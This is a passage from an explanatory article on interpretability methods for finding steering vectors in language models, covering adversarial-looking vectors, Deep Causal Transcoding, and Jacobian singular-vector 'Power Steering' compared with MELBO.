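The post's author suggests two reasons why such routes might exist. The model may store copies of common concepts in several perpendicular directions, although 800 copies seems like far too many. Or the vectors may be adversarial, meaning that they exploit responses to activations that ordinary text never produces. The vectors are very long, which fits the second explanation, but the training did not penalise length, so shorter ones might exist. The number of successful vectors also varied a lot between concepts, which the author would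 not expect if the search could find adversarial vectors for anything. One could test whether the model uses any of the new directions by letting it write code normally and checking for large activations along them. Without that check, hundreds of vectors with the right effect are weak evidence that the model has even one more feature.

### From searching to calculating

Later methods try to describe the effects of many directions together. Mack's *Deep Causal Transcoding* trains a small MLP to predict how a change to the residual stream alters the activations ten or more layers later. Each MLP unit has an input direction, which detects part of the change, and an output direction, which describes the result. According to the post, the input directions work as steering vectors for a range of coherent behaviours, and ablating the output directions changes the model's behaviour in predictable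 ways. Researchers can therefore test the two directions separately, whereas a MELBO vector describes only the change to the residual stream.

For small pushes, one can do without a search. If J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the later activation changes with the earlier one, then

h(θ) − h(0) ≈ Jθ, and ‖Jθ‖² = θᵀJᵀJθ

The vector of a given length that maximises this is J's leading singular vector, which standard numerical methods can find quickly. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) calls this approach Power Steering and compares it with MELBO. The two gave closely matching results when measured by differences between logits. MELBO did modestly better on generated text, but Power Steering needed only a fraction of the computation. Both steered more strongly than differences of means. Useful vectors were easiest to find on prompts where the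 model faced a choice between different continuations, so the directions that seem important depend considerably on the prompt.

The expression θᵀJᵀJθ has the same form as the response with an exponent of 2, so singular vectors also can't separate more features than the stream has dimensions or distinguish two equally strong features from their mixtures. They still steer nearly as well as MELBO's vectors, so a method can evidently produce strong and sometimes interpretable changes in behaviour without identifying the individual features behind them.
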